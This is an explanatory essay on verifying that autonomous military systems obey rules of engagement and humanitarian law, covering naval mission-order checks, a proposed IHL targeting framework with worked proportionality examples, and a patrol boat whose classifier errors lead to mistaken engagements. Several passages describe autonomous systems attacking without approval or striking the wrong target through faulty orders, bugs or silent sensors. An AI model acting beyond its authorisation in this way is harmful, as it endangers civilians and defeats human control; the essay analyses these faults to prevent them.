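The query lists every goal that no other goal leads to. For this order, it should return 11.0, 22.0 and 43.0. Goal 11.0 belongs on the list because it is the launch, where the mission starts. The other two are mistakes in the order, since the drone cannot reach them. The drone cannot reach 22.1 or 22.2 either, but the query would miss them because 22.0 leads to one of them, which leads to the other. To find those, the planner would need a query that traces every route from the launch.

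The planner could repair the override with a small edit that sends the drone from step 41.5 to step 43.0, instead of step 36.0, after each round of the attack. The current mission order gives the commander one way to stop the attack, because an exception at step 36.0 returns the drone to tracking. But this works only if the drone treats an order to stand down as an exception. If it counts the stand-down order as a success, it goes on to the warning shot.

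Goals 37.0 and 41.0 contain identical instructions, titled "Attack pirate boats". Only the surrounding title and description make one of them a warning shot, so software that acted on the instruction alone would attack the boats when it should warn them.

Translating an order into code can hide some faults. When an order gives no failure branch for a goal, the converter copies the success branch and prints a warning, as a build log from the Naval Postgraduate School shows for the lifeboat mission. Goal 31.0 in the pirate order has no failure branch, so in the code the school generated from it, a drone that fails to confirm its authority carries on as if it had succeeded. Goal 32.3 still prevents an attack without approval, but a cautious planner would send the drone back to tracking. The copied branch looks like a deliberate choice, so a query can't reveal that the planner left out the failure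 branch.

The order is a research example with several notes still marked "TODO", so its mistakes are unsurprising. Some are easy to find by reading the file, which is an advantage of writing the mission in this form.

### What the checks establish

The full method is meant to establish that an order is complete, that its parts don't contradict each other, and that it carries the required constraints. The published checks address the first two aims more than the third. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, offers one query about the ontology itself and three to run on each mission, which list the goals with their branches, find the first goal, and find goals that can lead back to themselves. The site leaves checks for the necessary ethical constraints to future work.

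In the translated pirate order, the need for a commander's approval appears only in a comment, which a reasoner ignores. Suppose a planner removed goal 32.3 and sent the drone straight from classifying the boats to warning them. A careful reader might notice the change in the list of branches, but none of the published queries would flag it as an error.

Brutzman and colleagues claim that the ontology can validate that a robot will comply with its constraints in every possible execution of a mission. This depends on the "canIdentify" statements being true. If the vehicle's description includes the ability to recognise a protected zone, the reasoner accepts it without testing whether the vehicle can do so. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot understands its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to breach an ethical constraint.

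It also reports a difficulty with OWL, the language of the ontology, which treats a missing fact as unknown, not as false. If the ontology has a rule that every attack goal has an approval requirement, and a planner forgets to include one, the reasoner may infer that an unnamed requirement exists instead of reporting an error. This is a bad default for ROE because a commander would want the check to find missing permissions. The query for unreachable goals avoids the problem by counting only the links that are in the file. In 2022, the group was exploring SHACL, a language for data checks, as a replacement for this part of OWL.

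The hospital ship mission shows that a complete and coherent order can still lead robots to attack the wrong target. An enemy secretly boards the ship in harbour and attaches transmitters that imitate a threat. In one version of the defender's order, a swarm of robots attacks as soon as the signal passes a threshold, and damages or sinks the ship. Brutzman and colleagues call this a war crime. The other version requires identification and a human commander's permission before an attack. The commander withholds permission, and the robots search for the intruders instead.

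A test program then ran both orders through every sequence of successes, failures and exceptions. The Naval Postgraduate School's log records 93 paths and no infinite loops for each order. The order that sinks the hospital ship is complete and coherent, so a test for loops would not reject it. A check that every attack requires identification and approval would distinguish the two orders.

Even that check would be weaker than model checking the vehicle's behaviour. Like a model checker, it would explore every path, but only through the order and not through the code that carries it out. The order represents "Confirm identifications" as a name with three exits, while the vehicle runs code that sends a message, waits, interprets the reply and chooses an exit. If a bug made this code treat a garbled reply as approval, the drone would proceed without permission, and the order would still pass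 every check. AJPF runs the agent's own code, so it could expose the bug if its environment model included garbled replies.

### When the rules change every mission

An advantage of checking orders is that when commanders change the ROE, the planner can edit the order and check it again without changing the vehicle's program.

The check can also be quick. The pirate order has 49 goals, so a checker that recognises goals it has already visited examines at most 49 positions, or 98 if it also tracks whether the commander has given approval. By comparison, the humanoid robot's checks with three tasks covered 1.7 million states and took about three days for each law. The project's test program follows every path separately, which is less efficient than recognising visited goals. According to its help text, a large mission might take "days, years, or decades" to test in full.

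For the lifeboat mission, the program tested 1,363 paths and found infinite loops in 49. Loops are not always errors, since a drone should keep tracking a lifeboat until someone relieves it. But each loop needs a condition that ends it, such as low fuel or a time limit. Brutzman and colleagues leave it to future work to express all such conditions precisely.

Suppose new ROE withdraw permission to attack the pirates but still allow spoken warnings. The planner could change the success branch of 35.2 so that the drone keeps observing instead of counterattacking, then run a query to confirm that no route leads to 41.0. The planner would also have to search for other attack instructions, because the drone could still reach the one in the warning shot.

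If the rules change after launch, the vehicle has to receive the new order and verify that it is genuine. Brutzman and colleagues propose digital signatures and encryption, and suggest a shared message ledger that would reveal missing messages. These measures would help against forged permissions but wouldn't get a message through jamming.

A natural design would combine the two kinds of check. Engineers could model-check the vehicle's program once to show that it follows the links in any valid mission order and never treats silence as approval. Planners would then check each new order before launch. For the first check, Brutzman and colleagues propose a less formal method, a qualification process like the one sailors go through. A vehicle would start with rescues close to the ship, then progress to rescues at a distance, missions with lethal force, and finally missions against an enemy who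 uses deception.

### Tests and funding

Raytheon Missiles & Defense, a weapons manufacturer, paid for the 2020 study. Wu worked there, and two senior Raytheon staff were among the report's reviewers. The company has an obvious interest in the conclusion that ethical control makes for better warfighting, but the project publishes its orders, queries and code, so outsiders can check them for faults. CRUSER, the school's consortium for robotics research, funded later work on data from unmanned systems. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021), which shares its main title with the 2020 study, summarises that later work.

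The tests took place on computers. In one, recorded by the Naval Postgraduate School, the program presented each goal of the sailor mission, and a person standing in for the outside world typed whether it had succeeded, failed or ended in an exception. This tested the links between goals but not the vehicle's abilities. The group also simulated the sailor mission in the AUV Workbench. The 2020 report still calls for demonstrations of the whole method on every mission and recommends field experiments as a next step.

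In December 2020, the programmer Jon Cefalu presented the Python program for testing every path. He also connected the pirate mission to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used the language model GPT-3, to see how a scenario might develop. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, some of the game's replies were outlandish.

The latest event on the project's website is a symposium in March 2022. In October of that year, Brutzman (2022) adapted *SailorOverboard.xml* as a template for a course on networked unmanned systems. The website lists no publication or field experiment from 2025 or 2026, and no sea trial of a vehicle following one of the checked orders.

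### The same constraints as people

The project's long-term objective is to show that no technological limitation prevents robots from being held to the same kind of ethical constraints that already apply to people. This is plausible for constraints that consist of a permission, a place or a time. For example, "Do not fire until the commander has confirmed the identifications" means much the same for a drone as for a sailor, and the pirate order is an example of how to build it into a mission.

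Other constraints require recognising what people are doing. The pirate order depends on whether the pirates are retreating or attacking, but it has no goal for pirates who surrender. A sailor who saw them drop their weapons and raise their hands would know what to do without a specific order. A planner can add the missing goal, but the drone must then recognise surrender, and checking the order cannot establish that it is able to.

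People are also bound by more than their orders. A sailor ordered to fire on a hospital ship has a duty to refuse, but the robots given the faulty order attack it. Brutzman and colleagues would reply that only humans can bear moral responsibility, so the duty to refuse stays with the officers who write and approve the order. This is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The constraints apply to a team of people and machines, and the people have to supply any judgement the order leaves out.

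Constraints can also be wrong, whether people or robots follow them. In 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen. According to the 2020 report, the crew's ROE hindered their response to the suspicious boat. A drone guarding the ship under a coherent version of those rules would have had the same difficulty.

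## A targeting system designed around humanitarian law

In the naval pirate mission, a commander judges whether the boats are lawful targets, and the order only makes the drone wait for that judgement. Three researchers in the Netherlands have designed a system that would make such legal judgements itself. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022), a position paper, outlined the system. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) gave a fuller version with new formulas. The system is hypothetical, and its designers do not tie it to any particular weapon.

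They were answering critics who say that no AI could ever apply the main IHL rules on targeting. The rule of distinction permits attacks on military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. The rules on precautions require attackers to verify their targets, limit civilian harm as far as feasible, and call off an attack if the facts change.

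The design deliberately takes over everything a commander does when choosing and attacking a target, so that all the legal tests appear in one place. A real device might have only some of the modules. A smart missile, for example, might check proportionality and leave the rest to people.

### Learned scores and written tests

One half of the system lists possible attacks, predicts their results, and scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. Kwik and colleagues call this the cognitive part and expect it to rely largely on machine learning. The other half, the reasoning part, applies written legal tests to the scores.

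They divide the work this way because someone has to be able to establish afterwards why the system allowed an attack, which is hard with a neural network. The scores themselves need less explanation, because IHL doesn't require commanders to explain exactly how much weight they gave to each extra bystander injured, and no commander could.

| Module | What it works out | Inputs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
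| Available decisions | Possible attacks | Intelligence, state of the operation | Mostly data |
| Distinction | Which attacks have lawful targets | Possible attacks and their details | Mostly data |
| Result prediction | What each attack may cause, and how probably | Situation, remaining attacks | Mostly data |
| Evaluation | Scores for advantage and civilian harm | Predicted results | Data or a written formula |
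| Expected evaluation | Average scores, weighted by probability | Scores and probabilities | Written formula |
| Article 57(3) filter | Whether an equally useful attack would do less harm | Average scores | Written rule |
| Proportionality | Whether the harm is excessive | Average scores, a limit *p* | Written rule |
| Harm minimisation | Which attack does least harm for its advantage | Average scores | Written rule |
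| Treaties | Whether the weapon or its use is forbidden | Details of the attack, a list of prohibitions | Written rule |
| Goals | Whether the attack achieves enough | Average scores, the commander's minimums | Written rule |

The division resembles the one between a BDI agent and its perception layer. The Executive's sensors reported a fact, the presence of an intruder, but here the learned half also puts a figure on how bad it would be to destroy a house. That is a moral and legal judgement, and the figure enters the written tests unchecked.

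### From the goal to a target

The order of work comes from NATO's targeting cycle, in which a commander sets goals, analyses the targets, analyses the available weapons, assigns weapons to targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. Zurek and colleagues discuss no particular scenario, so the following one and all its numbers are invented.

An enemy rocket launcher in a village street is firing on a port. It receives orders from a command truck in a field outside the village. A drone with the proposed system is overhead.

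The commander first sets minimum scores, before any legal test applies. For example, an attack might have to bring at least 5 points of military advantage, which the system calculates from narrower values such as ground gained and disruption of the enemy.

The drone then lists its options, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. The distinction module removes any option aimed at something the drone may not attack, such as the house where the crew's families live. Zurek and colleagues assume that this module works. They expect that it will soon be feasible to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but much harder to decide whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities.

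The first test on the scores comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. If several targets offer "a similar military advantage", the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If destroying the truck would silence the launcher just as effectively as destroying the launcher itself, the drone should attack the truck, because there are no civilians in the field.

Both published formulas for this rule have faults. The 2022 version selects attack *x* if the two advantages are similar and *x* does less harm, and otherwise selects *y*, so when the advantages are not similar it selects *y* even if *x* is better in every respect. The 2023 version corrects this by rejecting an attack only if another has equal advantage and does less harm, but it requires the advantages to be exactly equal rather than similar. If the launcher scores 8.0 and the truck 7.9, the formula does not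 reject the attack in the street. Allowing a margin would solve this problem, but someone would have to decide how large a difference still counts as similar.

### One proportionality decision

Suppose the truck has driven away and only the launcher is left. The drone can fire a small missile at it, and the prediction module gives two possible results:

| Result (invented) | Probability | Advantage | Civilian deaths | Houses damaged |
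|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missile hits | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| The missile misses | 0.2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Weighting each result by its probability gives an expected advantage of 8, two expected deaths and two damaged houses. In the 2022 version, an attack is proportionate if

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the limit beyond which harm is excessive. Let *p* be 1. If the evaluation module counts each death as 2 points of harm and each damaged house as 1, the harm is 6 and the ratio is 0.75. The attack is legal.

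If each death counts as 4 points instead of the original 2, the harm rises to 10, the ratio becomes 1.25, and the same attack is illegal. The verdict changes at 3 points per death. At 2 points per death, the attack would also be illegal if the limit *p* were lowered to 0.7.

The figure of 2 or 4 might not appear anywhere in a finished system. Zurek and colleagues suggest two ways to build the evaluation module. Engineers could write a formula based on factors such as the weapon and the number of people nearby. A lawyer could then find the weight in the formula and object to it. Alternatively, human annotators could score many imagined results, and a program could learn to predict scores for new ones. The weight would then be implicit in the annotators' scores. Zurek and colleagues call this evaluation the key technical and moral challenge, and probably the most controversial part of their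 approach.

The result also depends on a less conspicuous number, the minimum probability that the system treats as a reasonable chance. It ignores any outcome less likely than that. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the missile ignites a fuel store and kills 100 people. Counting that risk adds two expected deaths, which doubles the total, and at 2 points per death the attack would fail. If the minimum is 5%, the system ignores the fuel store and the attack passes.

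The 2023 version of the proportionality test appears to contain a misprint. The test replaces harm with a score for civilians' wellbeing, which falls as harm rises, and passes an attack if the advantage is no greater than *p* times that score. As written, this makes an attack harder to justify the greater its advantage. If the wellbeing score is 2 and *p* is 5, an attack with an advantage of 8 passes and one with an advantage of 12 fails. The article's explanation in words is correct, so an engineer should start from that or from the 2022 ratio.

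### A forbidden bomb that blocks a lawful missile

IHL requires attackers to minimise incidental harm as far as is feasible, even when an attack passes the proportionality test. In the framework, this duty means choosing the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage. Suppose each death counts as 2 points of harm, and the drone also has a larger bomb that is certain to destroy the launcher, with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 7. The bomb's ratio of harm to advantage is 0.70 and the missile's is 0.75, so the framework selects the bomb even though it does more harm.

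A commander might lawfully make the same choice, since what is feasible depends partly on whether the attack will succeed. But the test requires that choice, because the missile fails it.

The treaties module then compares the details of each attack with a list of forbidden weapons and uses. Zurek and colleagues designed it for treaties, but it would also suit ROE. If the day's orders withhold air-dropped bombs, someone could add them to the list, and any attack that uses them would fail the module's check.

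The drone now has no permitted attack left. The orders forbid the bomb, and the missile fails because the bomb has a better ratio. The framework allows all the tests to run in parallel on the same set of options, so a forbidden weapon can rule out one that is otherwise allowed. An attack too minor to meet the commander's goals could have the same effect. Holding fire is the safer way to fail, but it leaves the launcher firing at the port. The remedy is to remove forbidden and useless options first, then minimise harm among the rest.

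If several attacks pass every test, the system ranks them by military advantage. This will rarely happen, because minimisation keeps only the attacks that tie for the best ratio.

As long as the weapon can still be recalled, the attacker must keep checking whether the facts have changed. Zurek and colleagues intend the system to run continuously and reconsider its decision when new intelligence arrives. IHL also requires an advance warning if an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Kwik and colleagues describe this duty, but neither version of the framework has a module for it.

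The last step, assessment, compares what happened with what the system predicted. For the drone, the predicted and actual numbers of deaths would be the obvious things to record. The law requires states to prevent and punish violations, so the system should also record which tests it ran and with what inputs. The Asser Institute's *'Iterative assessment'* (2025) announces later work by Kwik on reducing civilian harm over successive deployments of the same system.

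### What a proof could cover

The rule that no attack follows a failed test is well suited to model checking. In the notation used for the Executive, with *d* for a particular attack, it could read:

□(A attack(d) ⇒ (B lawful_target(d) ∧ B passed_all_tests(d)))

The framework's own formula for this step says that an attack is available if it passes the five tests, but not only if it passes them. A faulty system that made every attack available would therefore satisfy the formula. Zurek and colleagues clearly intend the stricter meaning, since they explain that when no option survives, no lawful attack meets the goals. The five tests also omit distinction, because an earlier module is supposed to have removed the unlawful targets already. Repeating the distinction test in the final condition would add little work and would catch an option that had bypassed that module.

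An engineer could check the property the way Dennis and colleagues checked the robot's consequence engine, by replacing the learned half with a component that produces every possible answer. Distinction and the five tests give 64 combinations of pass and fail for each attack, and only one combination should permit the attack.

Whether the test results are current matters more than the order of the tests. If a child walks into the street after the proportionality test, the drone must not act on the old result. Doing so would be the same fault as the Executive's use of a leftover fuel reading. An engineer could add a property requiring that every test has run since the last report.

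Some properties of the formulas can also be proved without deciding what the weights should be. More civilian harm should never make an illegal attack legal if the advantage stays the same, and more advantage should never make a legal attack illegal if the harm stays the same. Checking the second property would expose the misprint in the 2023 proportionality formula.

These checks rely on comparisons that hardly anyone disputes. Zurek and colleagues say that all commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. They consider it unclear whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum with all its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. No proof can establish that a weight of 2 or 4 expresses the law, because the treaty gives no numerical weights. Engineers could test the weights against the decisions of experienced officers and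 lawyers, but this would measure only agreement with those people.

### What the researchers have tested

Neither framework paper includes an implementation, a simulation or a formal proof. Kwik and colleagues leave verification to future work, but suggest statistical tests for the learned modules and formal and legal verification for the written ones.

*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a six-page conference paper by the three researchers and Mohajeriparizi, presents "a formal model and an experimental verification" of a system to control compliance, according to its abstract. Zurek and colleagues also cite work from 2022 as an experimental verification of some of the legal tests.

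Two related papers focus on proportionality. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, presents a model for weighing harm against advantage, intended to support human decisions. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) is another position paper, and discusses how to combine that weighing with the uncertainty of any attack. Nobody appears to have published a model check of the whole framework. In the wider field, a paper by Maathuis (2026) for a European conference on cyber warfare finds that computational models for military decisions still rarely address automated proportionality assessment.

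### Whether humanitarian law can be encoded

Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, call scholars who insist that autonomous weapons will never be able to comply with IHL "techno-pessimists". The problem with weights supports the pessimists less than it may seem to, because human commanders don't agree on the weights either. According to Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, reasonable commanders often differ on them even when the facts are fairly clear, and the law gives flexibility priority over consistency. A program therefore only needs a weight that a reasonable commander could have used. Other people can also inspect a written limit before the attack, which they can't do with a commander's intuition.

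Another argument is that decision-support software can help people comply with international humanitarian law by analysing more information more quickly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports this argument without endorsing it. The argument supports software that advises people more than it supports an autonomous drone.

A flexible legal standard is harder for a program to apply than for a person. An article on the legal website Just Security quotes the ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols, which gives attackers "a fairly broad margin of judgment" if they gather the necessary information and assess it reasonably and in good faith. The article objects that this does not tell a commander how to use the margin. She can still judge each case as it arises, but a programmer has to choose a number in advance. A number that is reasonable for a launcher firing on a crowded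 port may be unreasonable for the same launcher once it has run out of rockets.

Military advantage may be even harder to score than civilian harm. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* cites the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein's observation that the benefit of an attack often depends on how one interprets the operational picture at the time. The 10 points assigned to the launcher might be right if it is the enemy's last launcher and far too high if the enemy has forty more. Zurek and colleagues accept that commanders do not have to put either side of the comparison into numbers, but their system has to in order to compare them.

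In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Gunneflo and Noll argue that proportionality attracts this treatment because it and AI support for military decisions both build on cost-benefit analysis. But software can also influence the law. *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), a University of Amsterdam thesis, describes how people who retrain and adjust military AI models shape legal norms at the same time. If a technician changed the weight of a death from 4 to 2 in a software update, the drone would classify the attack on the launcher as legal, without any lawyer having approved the change.

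Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, doubts that encoding the rules one by one can work. He names three difficulties: rules come in different kinds, their words shift in meaning, and following one rule requires reasoning about the others. Words such as "excessive", "feasible" and "similar" are examples of the second difficulty. The forbidden bomb that blocks the lawful missile is an example of the third, and an engineer can fix that particular fault only after someone notices it.

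The Asser Institute (2023) reports that Woodcock, who helped to write the weighing model, later concluded that decision-support systems currently cannot make the contextual and qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. Kwik (2026), another of the researchers behind these models, listed the translation of IHL into concrete specifications as a problem for developers in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation in Brussels. To show how legality depends on context, he gave the example of a system that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, which might still be lawful if an army used it only in an empty desert. He was preparing a toolkit, planned for the last quarter of 2026, that lists the factors developers, commanders and operators should consider. It is meant to inform their judgement, whereas the 2022 framework would have replaced some of it.

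The objections apply more strongly to some rules than to others. A list of forbidden weapons is easy to encode. Article 57(3) needs a definition of "similar" but is otherwise simple. Proportionality is hard to encode, though some attacks are plainly lawful or plainly unlawful. A more cautious design could run the proportionality test with the full range of weights that reasonable commanders might use, and let the drone proceed only if the attack passed with all of them. In the village example, the missile passes at 2 points per death and fails at 4, so the drone would hold fire and ask a person. The experts would still have to agree on the range, which should be easier than agreeing on a single number.

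### The commander's responsibility

Zurek and colleagues hold that delegating a legal test to a machine never removes the commander's legal responsibility for the consequences. Delegation moves the commander's decision to before the launch, when the commander has to know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave, consider how the enemy might disrupt it, and restrict where and how it operates. The commander also decides whether to delegate a particular test.

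*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for the targeting decisions of large language models, interprets Article 57 more strictly, as requiring humans to plan and decide on an attack. On that reading, a commander could probably use the framework as an adviser but could not let it choose the target.

Zurek and colleagues offer an arrangement that would satisfy both views more easily, in which the commander scores the advantage and harm of each option and the program applies the written tests. If the program also does the scoring, people influence the scores only indirectly, through the formula they wrote or the examples they labelled. Zurek and colleagues leave open whether this counts as human control.

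The commander would be in an awkward position, because the legality of the strike in the village depends on whether the annotators treated a death as 2 points or 4, and the commander may never have met them or seen their answers. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, which introduces a policy brief by Kwik, recommends thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. For this system, the training should include cases close to the limit, so that commanders learn which attacks the drone would permit and can decide whether they would have ordered them.

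## A verified engagement rule fed by an imperfect classifier

The proofs described so far start from the agent's beliefs. Webster and colleagues assumed that the Executive's sensor notices every intruder, and Zurek and colleagues assumed that their system can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. The small example below uses an invented boat, orders and numbers to show what happens when such an assumption is slightly wrong.

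An unmanned patrol boat guards a naval harbour against small craft packed with explosives. A classifier, the program that sorts what the radar and camera pick up, reports whether each approaching contact is hostile. The boat may fire on a contact only if it believes the contact is hostile, believes it has authority to engage, and believes the area around the contact is clear of civilians. As a Gwendolen plan, this is:

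`+!defend(C) : { B hostile(C), B authority(C), B area_clear(C) } ← fire(C)`

For any one contact, the property to verify is:

□(A fire ⇒ (B hostile ∧ B authority ∧ B area_clear))

The boat either has each of the three beliefs or lacks it, which gives eight combinations.

| Believes hostile | Believes it has authority | Believes area clear | May fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
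| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

With random inputs, AJPF would reach all eight rows and report a violation if the boat fired in any of the last seven. The check is useful even though the plan has the same three conditions as the formula, because a real program has other plans too. If a plan for returning fire left out the condition about civilians, AJPF would find the omission.

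The formula is stricter than the orders in one respect. Dennis and colleagues define "A fire" as true whenever firing was the last action that changed the environment, so it stays true after the shot. Suppose a ferry comes into view a minute later and the boat, which has taken no action since, drops its belief that the area is clear. AJPF would report a violation even though the shot complied with the orders. The engineer would have to recognise this as a false alarm and not loosen the rule to get rid of it.

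### A silent sensor

"No" in the table can mean either that the boat believes civilians are nearby or that it has no belief about civilians at all. An engineer who writes the last condition as ¬B civilians_near ("does not believe civilians are near") treats having no belief as permission to fire.

| Civilian sensor | ¬B civilians_near | B area_clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reports civilians | False | False |
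| Reports a completed search with nobody found | True | True |
| Sends nothing | True | False |

If salt spray covers the lens, the boat with the negative condition can fire and the boat with the positive one can't. The American rule on surrendering soldiers had the same ambiguity.

Logic programmers often want a program to treat a statement as false if it cannot derive it, which they call negation as failure. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook, gives this negation its own symbol to distinguish it from ordinary negation. *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* illustrates it with a flight schedule. Someone who sees no ten o'clock flight to San Francisco on the list concludes that there isn't one. The same source quotes the logician Robert Kowalski, who points out that this inference assumes we have all the positive information there is. That assumption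 is reasonable for a flight schedule but not for a camera at sea.

A logic program can lose the difference between believing that something is false and having no information about it. *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024) discusses an agent whose only recorded belief is that Mary is a student. Under the original reading of basic logic programs, which dates from 1988, this agent believes that John is not a student. An agent that had never heard anything about John would have the same record.

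Writing "believes the area is clear" is therefore not enough if the program infers that belief from not having detected anyone. The published code for the rescue robot does something similar. The robot marks a square as empty when it is at the square and does not believe a human is there. Once it has marked every square, it believes the area is empty. A robot with a dead camera would mark every square as empty and leave the survivor behind, without violating the property about leaving that AJPF had verified. This does little harm in a demonstration where the sensors are assumed to work, but it would be a serious fault in a weapon.

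The patrol boat should add the belief area_clear only when the sensor reports that it has completed a search and found nobody. It should delete the belief once the search is out of date, as the Executive should have deleted its old fuel reading. The engineer can test whether the boat wrongly treats a lack of reports as evidence that the area is clear by using an environment model in which the civilian sensor never sends anything and verifying □¬A fire, which means that the boat never fires.

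### A boat that never fires

A boat that never fires also satisfies the engagement rule, a case specialists call vacuous satisfaction. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment", which holds for any system that never receives a request. They cite researchers at IBM in Haifa, who reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

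All three could occur on the patrol boat:

- In the design, the radio software might store the commander's permission as "authorised" while the plan looks for "authority". The boat then never fires.
- In the environment model, no contact might ever be hostile, so the checker never reaches the part of the program that shoots.
- In the specification, the formula might refer to "fire" while the program calls the action "launch". The formula's condition is then never true, and the boat could shoot at anyone and still pass.

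A pass alone does not distinguish the useless boat from the dangerous one.

A formula passes vacuously if some part of it can be replaced with anything without changing the result. The usual test for vacuity replaces part of the formula and runs the check again. If that part appears only once, trying "true" or "false", depending on its position, is enough. For the engagement rule, the engineer replaces the three conditions with "false". The formula then requires that the boat never fire, which is the same □¬A fire as in the test with the silent sensor. It should have passed in that test, but with all the sensors working it should fail, and the counterexample is a run in which the boat fires while holding all three beliefs. The engineer can show this run to the commander as an example of what the orders permit. This test does not require the boat to shoot, as a property that it eventually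 fires would.

The vacuity test can miss conditions that the check never exercised. Suppose the environment model grants authority in every run. A boat whose plan ignores authority would pass the engagement rule, and it would also fire in some runs, so it would pass the vacuity test too. Planting an error by deleting the authority condition from a correct plan would reveal the gap, because the boat would still pass the engagement rule.

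According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now a standard step in commercial model checkers, but the hand-written tests that programmers use to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work have no equivalent. Anyone who replaced the model checker with such tests would have to look for vacuous passes by hand.

### One thousand contacts

Suppose the boat's program has passed all these checks, and the boat now meets 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are hostile. The classifier reports 95% of the hostile contacts as hostile, and 2% of the others. To isolate the effect of the classifier, assume that the boat always has authority, that the area is always clear, and that it believes both. The average results are:

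| | Contacts | Engaged | Not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Not hostile | 950 | 19 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 66.5 | 933.5 |

Of the 66.5 contacts that the boat engages, 19 (about 29%) are not hostile. The property still holds in every run, because the classifier labeled each of the 19 as hostile. The model checker covered those runs when it tried the input "hostile" and confirmed that the boat follows its rule, but the model did not represent what the contact really was.

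A 2% error rate makes 29% of engagements mistakes because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1. The proportion of hostile contacts, called the base rate, matters as much as the quality of the classifier. With the same program, proof and classifier, about 81% of engagements would be mistakes if only 5 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, and about 2% if 500 were. A commander who knows only the classifier's error rates can't tell how many of the boat's targets will be harmless, and an estimate made one month may be badly wrong the next.

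Real weapons have operated at much lower base rates than this. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the Patriot air defence missile system performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how people work with the system, counted 11 engagements by American units. Nine were against missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes.

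Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation was even lower. At the patrol boat's rate of one false report in fifty, 41,000 sorties would have produced 820 mistaken engagements.

### A second look

An obvious remedy is to require two hostile reports before firing. If the classifier's errors are independent between reports, it misreports a harmless contact twice with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The boat then engages 0.38 harmless contacts and 45.1 hostile ones on average, and mistakes fall from 29% of engagements to about 0.8%. But it also misses 4.9 hostile craft on average, up from 2.5.

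Independence means that an error on the first look makes an error on the second no more likely. Two pictures from the same camera a few seconds apart are unlikely to meet this condition. A fast, low fishing boat heading straight for the harbour may look like an attacker in both. The benefit depends on how many of the 19 harmless contacts that fooled the classifier once will fool it again:

| Share of the 19 misreported again | Harmless contacts engaged | Share of all engagements |
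|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.38 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 15.2 | 25% |

The table assumes that misses of hostile craft remain independent, so the boat engages 45.1 hostile craft in every row. When half of the errors repeat, the second look loses most of its benefit.

More looks of the same kind may not help. If the 9.5 contacts in the third row are fishing boats that the classifier always labels as attackers, a third look would remove none of them. It would also miss about two more hostile craft, so the share of mistakes would rise from 17% to 18%.

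A different kind of evidence, such as a radio reply from the contact, is more promising, provided the same fault does not affect both sources. A human operator can also serve as the second check, but an operator who approves 95% of requests regardless of their content would leave the share of mistakes at 29%.

The engineer can add the second look to the formula by requiring two beliefs instead of one. AJPF would verify this version even if both beliefs came from the same blurred image. Probabilistic checkers can include error rates in the model, but someone still has to measure how often both beliefs are wrong at once.

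### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Human operators, not a BDI agent, ran the battery, and as far as is publicly known, no one had formally verified its decisions. The case is still relevant because the operators complied with their ROE while acting on a false identification.

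The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when a symbol on the battery crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming at them. The crew sent a signal asking the contact to identify itself and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The ROE allowed them to fire in self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, and they fired.

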